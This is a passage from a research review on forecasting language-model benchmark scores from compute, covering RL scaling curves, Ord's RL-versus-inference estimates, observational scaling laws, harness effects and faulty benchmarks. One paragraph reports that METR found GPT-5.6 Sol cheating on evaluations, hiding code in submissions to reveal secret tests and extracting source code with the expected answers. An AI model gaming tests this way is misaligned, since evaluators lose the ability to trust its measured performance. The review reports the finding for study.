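Between 2,000 and 8,000 GPU-hours, the two curves differ by less than one point. At 16,000 they differ by less than two points, still within the margin of 0.02. A developer who stopped there would consider either forecast confirmed, although the ceilings are ten points apart. Data from the first few hundred hours would help a little, since the curves give 0.28 and 0.30 at 500 GPU-hours. But Khatri and colleagues leave out the first 1,500 hours of most runs, because the pass rate behaves differently while the model is seeing the training problems for the first time.

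The ceiling can be identified only once the curve has visibly flattened. Shen and colleagues gave this as their reason for using a straight line in the chess study, where most runs ended long before that point.

Other groups have used the S-shaped curve with similar reservations. *Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance* (2026) applies it to a system that trains itself to prove theorems. The fits stayed stable when up to the last 30% of the data was left out, and dropping a random half of the points moved the fitted ceiling by only 1.1%. The paper still treats the fitted ceiling as a supplement to long runs, because the true ceiling can't be observed. The system's score is also easy to fit, because it counts every training problem solved so far and so can never fall. In *Rethinking Expert Trajectory Utilization in LLM Post-training for Mathematical Reasoning* (2025), most runs followed the curve,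 but some unstable ones did not. For those, the paper uses the best observed score as the ceiling, which describes the run but does not forecast it.

It may also be possible to forecast a run from the model's parameters. In *On Predictability of Reinforcement Learning Dynamics for Large Language Models*, Cai, Cao and colleagues (2025) split the difference between a model's parameters before and after RL into components by size. The largest component alone recovered about 99% of the improvement in reasoning, on average. It also changed almost linearly during training, so they could estimate the final parameters from its early path. This made training up to 2.5 times faster while keeping more than 96% of the final reasoning performance. They found neither property with SFT. The method gives a developer a model to test, which is better than a predicted score, but it needs access to the run and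 extrapolates only a few times beyond the early window.

### A new recipe has a new ceiling

The forecasts of Khatri and colleagues hold only for stable runs, and many runs were not stable. Their starting recipe broke down after about 3,500 GPU-hours, and a recipe modelled on DeepSeek's broke down after about 6,000. The breakdowns usually came with answers that exceeded the length limit and were truncated. In runs with the standard batch (768 attempts per update), performance typically fell and did not recover once 10% to 15% of answers were truncated. The formula cannot forecast a collapse because the performance it predicts can only rise, but a developer can watch the share of truncated answers as a warning.

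Recipes that work also differ in their ceilings. During RL, one set of processors writes the attempts and another updates the model. The two run different software, so they give slightly different probabilities for the same token. The update depends on the ratio of those probabilities, so small mismatches disturb the training. When Khatri and colleagues computed the model's last layer in 32-bit precision on both sets of processors, the fitted ceiling rose from 0.52 to 0.61. A forecast of the old recipe's ceiling, with a margin of 0.02, would have been 0.09 too low for the same model after this change.

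The size of such an effect depends on the rest of the recipe. Khatri and colleagues combined their best choices into a recipe they call ScaleRL, then reversed one choice at a time. Removing the precision fix made little difference to the 8-billion-parameter model, although it did hurt Llama 4 Scout. Most of the other reversals left the ceiling within the margin and changed only how fast the model approached it. Since the nine-point gain seen with one recipe almost disappeared with a better one, a forecaster could not add up the published effects of separate improvements.

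A recipe with a higher ceiling can also look worse for a long time. Raising the batch size from 768 to 2,048 increased the fitted ceiling from 0.610 to 0.645 but increased C_mid from about 2,500 to about 10,900 GPU-hours. After 8,000 GPU-hours, the standard run had made 90% of its gain and the large-batch run only 37%. A developer comparing them at that point would have picked the recipe with the lower ceiling, unless the fitted curves were already accurate enough to predict the crossing.

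Khatri and colleagues see the method mainly as a way to choose between recipes from short runs, and a predicted ceiling that is right to within a few points is often enough for that. People outside the company, however, do not know which recipe it will use next year. GPU-hours are also an awkward unit for them. One of the improvements in ScaleRL keeps processors from sitting idle, which makes the curve steeper in GPU-hours without the model learning more from each attempt.

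### From validation problems to other tests

Khatri and colleagues fitted their curves to the validation pass rate and did not fit a forecast to scores on outside benchmarks, which are what forecasters care about. They found that the two measurements generally move together, but in the runs with smaller batches, outside scores stalled early while the validation pass rate kept rising. On the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition for high-school students, scores rose consistently with RL compute under the ScaleRL recipe. Larger batches, longer answers and larger models all seemed to help the gains carry over to outside benchmarks. Khatri and colleagues left for later work the question of how well such gains generalise.

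Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) show in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* that gains on one test can be a poor guide to gains on another. They trained Qwen3-14B and Gemma-3-12B on the same 48,000 math problems with the same RL algorithm. Both improved at mathematics, but on many tasks outside mathematics and coding, one improved while the other got worse. On BoxNet, a reasoning task, Qwen's pass@1 rose from 3.8% to 9.9% and Gemma's fell. Adding 5,000 coding problems to Qwen's training improved its coding but did not improve its results on every other task.

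Cheng and colleagues' explanation is that RL changes which strategies a model prefers. On 240 questions, they compared 16 answers per question from Qwen before RL with 16 after it, and the average number of distinct strategies per question fell from 3.24 to 2.66. In their account, the score on a different task drops if that task needs a strategy that the model uses less after math training, which depends on the training problems, the task, and the tendencies of the base model. The answers give this account some support, but a language model sorted them into strategies, and the theory simplifies the process heavily. The account also fits the evidence that training on one subject has no fixed effect on another.

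Cheng and colleagues also derive both the S-shaped curve and the straight line from their model, as local approximations. This gives some reason to expect the curves to fit over a limited range, but not far outside it. When they fitted both curves to the early part of their own runs, how accurately the curves predicted the later part depended on the mixture of training problems and the subject of the test.

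### Win rates instead of rewards

Forecasts sometimes fail because of the unit used to measure performance. In *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws*, Zheng, Lyle and colleagues (2026) found a unit that works better than the usual one for game-playing programs. They trained programs at Google DeepMind, without pretraining, on two games. In Starpilot the player controls a spaceship, and in Craftax it explores, fights and collects resources. The usual unit is the average reward per game, which need not rise smoothly as a program learns because game designers choose the rewards somewhat arbitrarily.

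Zheng and colleagues converted the rewards into Elo scores, the system used to rank chess players. Every program played the same 1,024 game levels, and in each pair, the program that earned more on a level won it. They calculated each program's score from the win rates of all pairs. A 400-point lead means ten-to-one odds of winning, so an Elo difference is the logit of the win rate multiplied by a constant, and it has no floor or ceiling.

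The Elo score of the best model at each level of compute rose by about 241 points in Starpilot and 224 in Craftax for every tenfold increase in compute. A model with ten times the compute therefore does better on nearly 80% of levels. Zheng and colleagues fitted a straight line to runs between 10^15 and 10^17 FLOP and tested it on larger runs.

| Compute beyond the fit | Starpilot, error in win rate | Craftax, error in win rate |
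|---|---|---|
| 10 times | +5.8 points | −6.4 points |
| 100 times | +11.3 points | +11.4 points |

An error of zero would mean that the real program and the predicted one each win half the time. At a hundred times the compute, the forecast was too high in both games by about 80 Elo points, a third of the gain from a tenfold increase in compute. Two games are too few to establish whether the line bends. Straight lines fitted to the average reward did much worse, and in Craftax the line did not fit even the runs it was fitted to.

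The result has an exception in Craftax, where a larger model beat a smaller one at 10^14 FLOP, lost to it at 3 × 10^14 and beat it again at 10^15. Zheng and colleagues suspect that the programs were giving up fighting enemies for a more rewarding skill, finding the entrance to a dungeon. Swapping skills would take no extra capacity, so the smaller model would have gained from seeing more of the game for the same compute. The researchers left these early runs out of some of their fits, and they doubt that a single law covers all games.

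Elo makes forecasting easier partly because it only ranks programs within one group and does not measure how many enemies a program can beat or how far it gets. The equivalent for a language model would be a forecast that next year's model will beat this year's on 80% of problems, without predicting how many problems either one will solve.

### RL compute against inference compute

Forecasting is harder still for language models, because their scores also depend on inference compute, the computation they spend on each answer. A model trained with RL usually writes a long chain of reasoning before it answers. Toby Ord, a philosopher at the University of Oxford, argued in his October 2025 essay *How Well Does RL Scale?* that most of the benefit of RL comes through this longer reasoning, and that more RL compute alone yields surprisingly little.

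His main evidence is a pair of charts that OpenAI published in September 2024 with o1, its first reasoning model. They show accuracy on AIME problems, one against RL compute and the other against inference compute. Both compute axes are logarithmic and span a factor of about 100. Ord read the charts as showing that 100 times more inference compute raised the score from roughly 20% to 80%, while 100 times more RL compute raised it from about 33% to 66%. He estimated that, at the RL rate, going from 20% to 80% would take 10,000 times more RL compute.

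On the logit scale used earlier for benchmark scores, 20% is −1.39 and 80% is 1.39, a difference of 2.77. The RL chart rises from −0.71 (33%) to 0.66 (66%) over two tenfold steps, a gain of 1.37, or 0.69 per step. At that rate, going from 20% to 80% takes 2.77/0.69, or about four steps. Ord also used a second chart, from the launch of OpenAI's o3 model in April 2025, in which the score rises from about 26% to 88% over four tenfold steps.

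| Chart | Reading | Logit gain per tenfold increase | Increase needed to go from 20% to 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inference compute, o1 | 20% to 80% over 100 times | 1.39 | 100 times |
| RL compute, o1 | 33% to 66% over 100 times | 0.69 | 11,000 times |
| RL compute, o1 and o3 | 26% to 88% over 10,000 times | 0.76 | 4,500 times |

According to the first two rows, a tenfold increase in RL compute moves the logit half as far as a tenfold increase in inference compute, so it has about the same effect as a threefold increase in inference compute. Ord found the same ratio when he compared successive models. On OpenAI's charts, o3 matches o1 with about a third of the tokens, and GPT-5 matches o3 with about a third of o3's tokens. OpenAI had said that o3 used about ten times as much RL compute as o1, but Ord inferred the tenfold increase for GPT-5 from this pattern. New models also differ in more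 than RL compute, so some of the threefold reduction in tokens may have other causes.

An earlier essay, *Evidence that Recent AI Gains are Mostly from Inference-Scaling*, splits the gain differently. Ord compared Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.6 with the reasoning model Claude Sonnet 3.7, which he assumed had started from Sonnet 3.6. He drew a trend line through Sonnet 3.7's scores at different answer lengths and measured how far below the line Sonnet 3.6 fell. That gap is the gain from RL at equal length, and the rest of the gain comes from longer reasoning.

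| Benchmark | Gain at equal length (points) | Gain from longer reasoning (points) | Share from longer reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH, hardest level | 6 | 28 | 82% |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 9 | 15 | 63% |
| OTIS Mock AIME (practice competition problems) | 4 | 45 | 92% |

The split is useful for estimating the cost of running a model, but the two sources of the gain are not independent. Ord stresses that RL taught the model to make good use of reasoning up to 30 times as long. Without that training, the extra tokens would have helped much less. Two researchers at Epoch AI, an institute that tracks trends in AI, had looked at the same data and credited about half of the gain to each source.

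The ceiling on an RL curve also depends partly on how many tokens the model may use in training. When Khatri and colleagues raised the limit on answer length from about 14,000 to 32,000 tokens, the fitted ceiling rose from 0.610 to 0.645, and the model needed more than four times as many GPU-hours to make half of its gain.

### Why Ord expected RL to become expensive

Ord was as concerned about the cost of RL as about the slopes. When RL is a small part of training, scaling it up adds little to the total cost. If RL compute grows tenfold from 1% to 10% of pretraining compute, the total cost of training rises by only 9%. Once RL compute equals pretraining compute, the next tenfold increase multiplies the total cost by 5.5, since 1 + 1 becomes 1 + 10. A chart from the launch of Grok 4 in July 2025 suggested that its developer, xAI, was already using as much compute for RL as for pretraining.

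He also estimated how much more RL compute it would take to match a jump like the one from GPT-3 to GPT-4, which used about 100 times more pretraining compute. Earlier research suggested that a 100-fold increase in training compute is worth about a 1,000-fold increase in inference compute. RL needs twice as many tenfold increases as inference for the same gain, so it would take 1,000,000 times more RL compute. He concluded that another tenfold increase might still bring a jump in reasoning ability, but that this would be "the end of the line for cheap RL-scaling". *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?*, the paper version from November 2025, allows for "another jump or two" from a further 10-fold or 100-fold increase.

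Part of Ord's explanation for the shallow slope does not work. He pointed out that RL gives a model less than a ten-thousandth as much information per unit of compute as next-token prediction. But a constant disadvantage shifts a curve to the right on a logarithmic axis without changing its slope. The slope would become shallower if the disadvantage grew during training, as it might if answers got longer but each still earned a single reward.

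### How firm is the figure of 10,000?

The estimate depends on a few points on a few charts, all from one company and nearly all on one kind of mathematics problem, and small errors in reading them change the result greatly. If the RL curve on the o1 chart ran from 30% to 69%, an error of three points at each end, going from 20% to 80% would take an increase of about 2,300 times. If it ran from 36% to 63%, the increase would be about 100,000 times. The figure of 1,000,000 is even more uncertain because it also depends on a second rough exchange rate. With the same two readings, it becomes about 100,000 or about 30 million.

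Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (February 2026) makes a similar complaint that the RL data are thin, since Ord took the slopes from a few points on an axis without numbers. The objection about the axis is weaker than it seems, because the paper version of Ord's essay includes a copy of the o1 chart with relative compute marked on the axis, which confirms the 100-fold range. The o3 chart also roughly agrees with the o1 chart. However, both charts describe only what OpenAI's methods achieved at the time.

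Epoch AI thinks those methods have probably improved, because OpenAI had little reason to use RL compute efficiently while it was a small part of the cost. Epoch AI cites runs by Khatri and colleagues as evidence that algorithms can change the slope. ScaleRL's slope in those runs was more than twice as steep as that of the recipe modelled on DeepSeek's, though the runs used much less compute than OpenAI did.

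The main runs of Khatri and colleagues differ even more from Ord's slope. By their fitted constants, those runs went from 20% to 80% of their total gain with a four- or fivefold increase in compute. This does not refute Ord's slope, because their total gain ended at a pass rate of about 65% on validation problems, while Ord's calculation assumes a curve that reaches 100% on AIME. A model that goes over the same problems many times in a single run may also improve quickly and then have nothing left to learn from them. OpenAI's curves cover a 1,000- to 10,000-fold increase in compute, and the company may have added problems along the way. Nobody outside the company knows whether it did, so the data do not settle which slope applies to the next model.

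Ord and Epoch AI agree that, for tasks a model can already solve with some amount of reasoning, extra inference compute is often a cheaper way to raise the score than extra RL compute. They also agree that RL opens up harder tasks largely by letting models work productively for longer. Ord's exchange rate cannot apply to those harder tasks, because no amount of extra reasoning lets the earlier model solve them. Forecasters can therefore use the rate only for benchmarks on which the existing model already makes progress.

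Ord and Epoch AI disagree about whether the cost of long reasoning lasts. Ord argues that the developer pays it again with every answer. Epoch AI replies that the price of reaching any given level of ability falls by a factor of very roughly five to ten each year, as companies train smaller models to imitate larger ones, shorten the reasoning and buy better hardware. On FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, OpenAI's o4-mini needed about 43 million output tokens to score about 27% in April 2025. In December 2025, GPT-5.2 needed about 5 million to reach that score. Its tokens cost more, so the total cost fell only about threefold in eight months, or about fivefold a year. Epoch AI adds that the trend may slow, and that small models trained to imitate large ones tend to do better on benchmarks than in other uses.

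The FrontierMath figures also show a problem with using published scores to measure RL compute. Two models can both score 27% even though one uses eight times as many tokens as the other, and the same model's score can vary widely with its reasoning setting or tools. Before fitting an RL curve to published scores, a forecaster has to know how much reasoning each model was allowed.

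## How far does training compute explain the scores of released models?

In nearly all the experiments so far, one team trained the models and controlled how they differed. Outside forecasters usually have only the models companies release, which differ in training text, recipe and post-training as well as compute.

### Pooling models from many families

The simplest approach is to plot the scores of public models against their training compute and fit one curve through all of them. David Owen did this in a 2024 study of benchmark forecasting, pooling several families of models. A family is a group of models that one developer trains with the same recipe at different sizes. Fitting a single curve assumes that the same compute produces the same ability in every family, which is far from true.

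Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024), in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, kept the pooled data but allowed for these differences. They collected the scores of 77 base models from 21 families on tests of knowledge, common sense, mathematics, programming and other skills. They used principal component analysis to find a few weighted combinations of scores that account for most of the differences between models. One combination, roughly an average of all the tests, accounted for nearly 80% of the variation. Adding two more, which emphasized reasoning and programming, brought the total to about 97%.

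They treat these combinations as measures of capability, S, and connect them to compute and to harder tests with two equations:

S = θ·log(C) + ν

logit(score) = β·S + α

C is pretraining compute. The constants θ and ν differ between model families, while α and β are the same for all. Within each family, a linear fit to log compute explained more than 90% of the variance in the main capability measure.

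In an invented example, two model families each gain one unit of S from every tenfold increase in compute. At 10^24 FLOP, family A has an S of 2.0 and family B has 2.5. If logit(score) is S − 2, their models score 50% and 62% on the harder test. Family A would need about three times as much compute to match family B's score.

The equation for the score does not include compute, so Ruan and colleagues could apply it to GPT-4, whose compute OpenAI never published. They predicted GPT-4's results on tests of AI agents from its scores on simpler benchmarks, after fitting the equation only to models weaker than GPT-3.5. They also predicted several supposedly emergent abilities using models weaker than Llama 2 7B, an open model from Meta with 7 billion parameters. These checks all used models that already existed, but Ruan and colleagues published their fitted laws so that they could be tested on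 later models.

The method is less helpful for a model that does not exist yet. Nobody knows θ and ν for a new family until its developer has trained some of its models, and the simpler scores that the method needs are available only once the model is. The method can be used to predict that a model good at one set of tests will be good at another, but a forecast from compute still requires the new family's efficiency.

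### Training on tasks that resemble the test

Some apparent efficiency may come from training models for the test. *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence* (Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt, 2024) compared 56 base models with 70 million to 70 billion parameters, split into those trained before and after November 2023, when technical reports began to describe pretraining on material that resembles benchmarks. Some developers added question-and-answer data to the pretraining text, and others chose the text mixture that gave the best benchmark scores. Neither method requires training on the actual test questions.

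At the same pretraining compute, the newer models scored 7 points higher on MMLU and 19 points higher on GSM8K. The researchers then fine-tuned all 56 models on the same data and tested them again. For MMLU they used about 100,000 multiple-choice questions from other benchmarks, and for GSM8K about 600,000 math problems. The older models improved much more than the newer ones, and the remaining gap was small and not statistically significant.

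The gap could have come from newer models memorising leaked questions, so Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues checked ARC Challenge and HellaSwag, two fill-in-the-blank tests on which newer models had no advantage. When they rewrote the questions as multiple choice in the style of MMLU, the newer models scored higher than the older ones. This suggests the newer models had become better at multiple-choice questions in general. Giving models the same fine-tuning also made abilities appear in much smaller models, including on MMLU, where changing the metric does not remove the jump in scores.

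These results strengthen the case that compute explains ability when models get the same preparation, but companies do not prepare their models equally, which makes published scores harder to forecast from compute. Two models with the same compute could differ by 19 points on GSM8K, and a forecaster would have to guess how much the next developer will train on similar problems. Such training may also be worthwhile, since adding mathematics to the pretraining text makes a model better at mathematics. That ability is real even though an older model can catch up with 200 million tokens of extra training.

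### The best score a budget can buy

The average score at a given compute is therefore a poor guide to what the next developer could achieve. Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, estimated the best score a developer can realistically reach after post-training. They used about 5,000 models from the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking of open models tested with the same software, and tested more than 2,000 others themselves. Each data point pairs a post-trained model's score with the pretraining compute of its base model, so hundreds of variants can share the same compute value.

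Many of those variants are weak, so an ordinary fit to the average score would mostly describe them. The highest score is also a poor guide, because it tends to rise with the number of variants people try and may come from one odd model. One variant of Llama 3.2 1B, with "Benchmaxx" in its name, scored 83% on BBH, a set of difficult tasks from BIG-Bench, and 48% on the hardest problems in MATH. The next best variants of that model scored 36% and 8%, respectively. Zhang and colleagues did not investigate why.

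They chose the 98th percentile, the score that only 2% of models at a given compute exceed, and call its curve a capability boundary. To fit it, they penalise the curve by 0.98 for each point by which a model's score lies above it and by 0.02 for each point by which a score lies below it. If 1,000 models have the same compute and 20 of them lie above the curve, raising the curve by one point removes 0.98 of penalty for each of those 20 and adds 0.02 for each of the other 980. Both changes total 19.6, so the curve stays where it is. If 30 models lay above it, raising the curve would reduce the total penalty, so the fit would move it up.

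The curve itself is S-shaped in the logarithm of compute:

boundary = y₀ + L / (1 + exp(−(a + b·log₁₀ C)))

The fitted parameters are the floor y₀, the height L, and the constants a and b, with b restricted to non-negative values so that the boundary never falls as compute increases. The table gives the boundaries at 10^24 FLOP, about the compute needed to pretrain a model with 70 billion parameters on 2.4 trillion tokens. Zhang and colleagues also fitted a separate boundary to each of three periods between mid-2022 and the end of 2024, and tested each one on models from the following three months.

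| Benchmark | What it tests | Boundary at 10^24 FLOP | Over time |
|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval | Following explicit instructions | 82.8% | Moved, mostly in the earliest comparison |
| BBH | Difficult tasks from BIG-Bench | 70.0% | Stable |
| MMLU-Pro | A harder version of MMLU | 56.3% | Stable |
| MATH Level 5 | The hardest problems in MATH | 53.9% | Moved |
| MuSR | Reasoning in several steps | 53.5% | Stable |
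| GPQA | Graduate-level science | 42.4% | Stable |

Four benchmarks were stable, meaning that the share of the next period's models scoring at or below the boundary was within two percentage points of the expected 98%. A boundary could therefore pass with anywhere from 0% to 4% of models above it. The measure counts how many models beat the boundary, not by how much. The test covered only levels of compute that appeared in both periods, so it shows that a boundary lasted for a few months and gives no evidence about larger training runs.

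Including compute modestly improved the predictions. The S-shaped boundary had an average coverage error of 2.2 points on the next period's models, compared with 3.6 for a flat line that ignored compute. A more flexible curve did no better. There are also few models at the top of the distribution. Llama 3 8B had 197 variants in the last period, so only about four of them lie above the 98th percentile.

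### Why the boundary in mathematics moved

On MATH Level 5, newer models beat the old boundary more often than expected, mainly at high compute. Zhang and colleagues found the same pattern when they tested 2,400 models released between April 2024 and March 2026 that were missing from the leaderboard. The leaderboard boundary still contained nearly all the best results on the other benchmarks, but several models were well above it on MATH.

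A second fit uses model size and release date instead of compute. For a model with 13 billion parameters, the estimated boundary rose from 3% at the start of the data to 94% at the end on MATH Level 5, and from 15% to 52% on MMLU-Pro. Pretraining a model of that size on 13 trillion tokens takes about 10^24 FLOP, and the table gives 53.9% on MATH for that amount of compute. The 94% and 53.9% estimates come from different fits and are not strictly comparable, but the gap suggests that the pooled 53.9% is already out of date as an estimate of what a model trained with that much compute can score.

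Post-training probably explains most of the difference between benchmarks. On MMLU-Pro, base models already scored close to the boundary, so post-training added little, but on MATH Level 5 and IFEval they scored far below it. Scores that depend mostly on knowledge from pretraining remain closely related to pretraining compute, while scores that depend on post-training rise whenever developers find a better method.

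Zhang and colleagues conclude that compute predicts the score a base model could reach after post-training better than it predicts the base model's own score. Base models with more compute sometimes scored lower than smaller ones, whereas the boundary of scores after post-training rose much more consistently. Part of that consistency must come from how the boundary is measured, since a percentile taken over many models will be smoother than the scores of single models.

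They also repeated Ruan and colleagues' analysis of shared abilities. Three combinations of scores again accounted for most of the variation, about 95%, but only the main one clearly rose with compute. Scale seems to increase general ability, while the emphasis on particular skills seems to depend more on other choices.

The results above are for open models, whose compute outsiders can usually work out. Zhang and colleagues fitted boundaries to public data on leading commercial models and found that scores on GPQA Diamond rose with compute, but scores on MATH Level 5 and a set of practice AIME problems did not.

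### Unpublished compute at the frontier

Those fits could include only models whose training compute outsiders knew or had estimated, because developers of leading models publish little about it. Estimates can still be good enough to rank models. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) concluded that GPT-5 was very likely the first main GPT model to use less training compute than its predecessor, though it called the exact numbers uncertain. By August 2025, GPT-5 was nevertheless outperforming GPT-4.5 on useful tasks such as coding and search.

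Epoch AI's explanation is that OpenAI moved its effort to post-training. Before reasoning models, most developers used about 100 times as much compute for pretraining as for post-training. The methods behind those models made extra post-training so effective that a developer could cut pretraining compute to roughly a tenth without losing performance. In Epoch AI's example, a model costs $200 million to pretrain and $2 million to post-train. With the new methods, $20 million of pretraining and the same $2 million of post-training would match its performance for about a ninth of the total cost. The estimate of a tenfold reduction is rough because it comes from limited data and varies by benchmark.

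OpenAI could in principle have applied the new methods to a model as large as GPT-4.5. Epoch AI thinks OpenAI lacked the time, the post-training data and the compute for experiments, and that competition in coding pushed it to release something sooner. Like Ord, Epoch AI expected that scaling post-training would come to require a lot of compute, so it thought GPT-6 would probably use more compute than GPT-4.5.

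Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* notes that each earlier generation of GPT was roughly a hundred times larger than the one before, so on that trend GPT-5 would have used about 10^27 FLOP in pretraining. If GPT-4.5 used about ten times GPT-4's compute, as outside analysts assume, and GPT-5 used less than GPT-4.5, the trend overestimates GPT-5's compute by at least a factor of ten.

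GPT-5 does not show that pretraining had stopped working. *Pre-training isn't dead, it's just resting*, an undated blog post by tmychow, fitted a trend to Meta's eight text-only Llama 3 models, which range from 1 billion to 405 billion parameters, and used it to estimate how much better than GPT-4 a model with ten times the compute should be. GPT-4.5 did at least as well as the trend implied. Applying a trend from Meta's models to OpenAI's is risky because of the differences between model families. Still, the post plausibly suggests that more pretraining kept improving models at about the old rate while post-training improved them faster.

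Training compute would be hard to define even if companies disclosed everything. Epoch AI counts only the final training run. OpenAI's total spending on compute for research grew from about $5 billion in 2024 to a projected $9 billion in 2025, so if experiments are included, GPT-5 probably took more compute to develop than GPT-4.5. A company can also use a large model to write training text for a smaller one, and it is unclear whether the smaller model's total should include the compute used for the large one.

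The largest training runs also do not always produce the best models. Epoch AI estimated that most of the leading models released in the two and a half years after GPT-4 used less than three times GPT-4's training compute, even though the compute used in the largest runs was growing about fivefold a year. Meta's Llama 4 Behemoth used more than three times GPT-4's compute and did not clearly beat its rivals.

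### One model, several scores

Even if a forecaster knew a model's training compute, the model's benchmark score would still depend on how the evaluators ran the test. The harness, which is the software, prompts and tools used to run a model on a benchmark, can affect the score by more than the difference between two generations of models.

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of unfamiliar puzzle games that a model has to learn without instructions. A model scores higher the fewer actions it needs compared with people. ARC Prize, the organisation behind the benchmark, tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in September 2026 with two harnesses and several settings for how much the model reasons, and published the results in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*.

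| Reasoning setting | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The Standard harness is the same for every company's models and carries forward only the notes the model writes. The Provider Adapter harness uses OpenAI features that preserve the model's hidden reasoning between moves and summarise long conversations. With the Provider Adapter, Astra scored 34 points higher at its lowest reasoning setting than it did at its highest setting in the Standard harness. In the Standard harness, Astra also scored twice as high with no reasoning as with a little, so a higher reasoning setting doesn't reliably give a higher score.

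OpenAI had argued for those features two months earlier in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), which tested an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, on the public games. The official harness discarded the model's reasoning after each move and dropped the oldest messages once the conversation passed 175,000 characters, so Sol had to work out each game again at every step. Keeping the reasoning and summarising the conversation raised its score from 13.3% to 38.3% and cut its output tokens to a sixth. OpenAI benefits from a setup that makes its models look better, but its explanation is credible and the new settings match how its products run.

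ARC Prize now reports both results because it thinks they measure different things. The Standard harness compares companies on equal terms, and the Provider Adapter harness shows what a model can do with its developer's tools. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that a widely repeated comparison mixed the two, setting Astra's 99.9% on the Provider Adapter harness against Sol's 7.8% on the Standard harness. TNW had itself printed those two figures together. On the Standard harness alone, the score rose from 7.8% for Sol to 62.7% for Astra, which is still a very large gain.

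The scoring rules can matter as much as the software. METR (2026), a research organisation that tests AI systems, measured the time horizon of GPT-5.6 Sol. A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. Sol cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same harness. In one task it hid code in its submissions to reveal the secret tests, and in another it extracted source code that gave the expected answer.

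METR's usual rule counts such attempts as failures, which gives a time horizon of about 11.3 hours, with a 95% interval of 5 to 40 hours. Leaving the attempts out gives 71 hours, with an interval of 13 to 11,400 hours, and several of the longest tasks then have no data. Counting the attempts as successes gives more than 270 hours. The Decoder, a news site, reported that only five of the 228 tasks in METR's suite are meant to take 16 hours or longer, so a few attempts can change the estimate a lot.

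METR does not consider any of the three figures robust. It based its conclusion that Sol was not far beyond other leading models partly on benchmark scores that OpenAI shared and partly on the long-term trend in AI capabilities. That is a reasonable way to judge one model, but because the judgment relies on the trend, a forecaster can't use it as evidence that the trend continued. METR also worked under a confidentiality agreement and needed OpenAI's approval before publishing, although it says the review changed none of its conclusions.

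### Wrong answers and leaked questions

A benchmark score can also misrepresent ability because some of the problems are faulty. SWE-bench Verified, a standard measure of coding ability since August 2024, asks a model to fix real bugs in open-source software and runs tests to check each fix. OpenAI withdrew its support for the benchmark in *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) after an audit. It examined the 27.6% of problems that models often failed and found that at least 59.4% of these had tests that reject correct fixes, so at least 16% of the whole benchmark is faulty.

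Errors on this scale would distort a curve fitted to the scores. If no model can pass 16% of the problems, and a better model solves 90% of the rest where an earlier one solved 80%, the published score rises from 67% to 76%. On the logit scale, that gain is about half as large as the gain on the solvable problems. A forecaster who expects scores to approach 100% would mistake this for a slowdown.

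Leaked answers, by contrast, raise scores. The bugs come from public code that many companies train on, and OpenAI found that every leading model it tested could reproduce some of the original human fixes. A model that can reproduce the original fix can pass a test that rejects other correct ones, so the faulty problems favour models trained on the answers. OpenAI recommended replacing the benchmark with a newer one, SWE-Bench Pro. A later audit, described in OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, estimated that about 30% of SWE-Bench Pro's tasks are also broken.

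Zhang and colleagues tried to detect leaked test questions from scores alone. If MATH-500, a set of 500 problems from MATH, and the 2025 AIME both follow S-shaped curves in compute, a model's logit score on one should predict its logit score on the other. Models released after the 2025 AIME could have trained on its questions, so they should do better on it than their MATH-500 scores predict. Among 90 models, the newer ones did slightly better by this measure, but the difference was not statistically significant. All 90 models came out after MATH-500, so a leak from that test could have affected every one.

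Keeping a benchmark's questions secret does not protect it from errors. The problems in FrontierMath are largely unpublished, and expert mathematicians vetted them. In May 2026, Epoch AI reported on its *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* page that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. The corrected version, released on 12 June 2026, addressed errors in 42% of problems, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* page. Epoch AI corrected 135 of the original 350 problems and removed 12, leaving 338.

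Epoch AI found that the corrections to FrontierMath raised scores but left the ranking of models broadly similar, according to Backlist's *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems*. The faulty version was therefore still a fairly good guide to which model was best. But a curve fitted to the scores has to use one version throughout, because switching versions adds a jump that doesn't come from any improvement in the models.

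## How well have trends and expert forecasts predicted benchmark scores?

Harnesses, faulty problems and revised versions can all change the scores on a single benchmark. Epoch AI also finds that benchmarks tend to saturate within one to three years, as the best models reach the ceiling. To get a longer record, researchers combine many benchmarks into one measure, and these combined measures have been much easier to extrapolate than the individual tests.

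### How the Epoch Capabilities Index works

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) gives each model one number for its general capability. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, developed the method behind it. They assume that a model's score on a benchmark follows an S-shaped curve:

score = σ(α(C − D))

C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α is the slope, which is large when all the problems on a benchmark are about equally hard. The function σ, the inverse of the logit, turns any number into a score between 0 and 1. A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty scores 50%. Ho and colleagues chose the values of C, D and α that best fit 1,324 published scores of 179 models on 38 benchmarks. By June 2026 the index covered 41 benchmarks.

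The method depends on models that have taken several tests. Suppose model A took only an easy test and scored 50%, and model C took only a hard test and also scored 50%. Model B scored 80% on the easy test and 20% on the hard one. If both tests have a slope of 1, B's capability is 1.39 units above the easy test's difficulty and 1.39 units below the hard test's. The hard test is therefore 2.77 units harder than the easy one, and C is 2.77 units more capable than A, even though they have no test in common.

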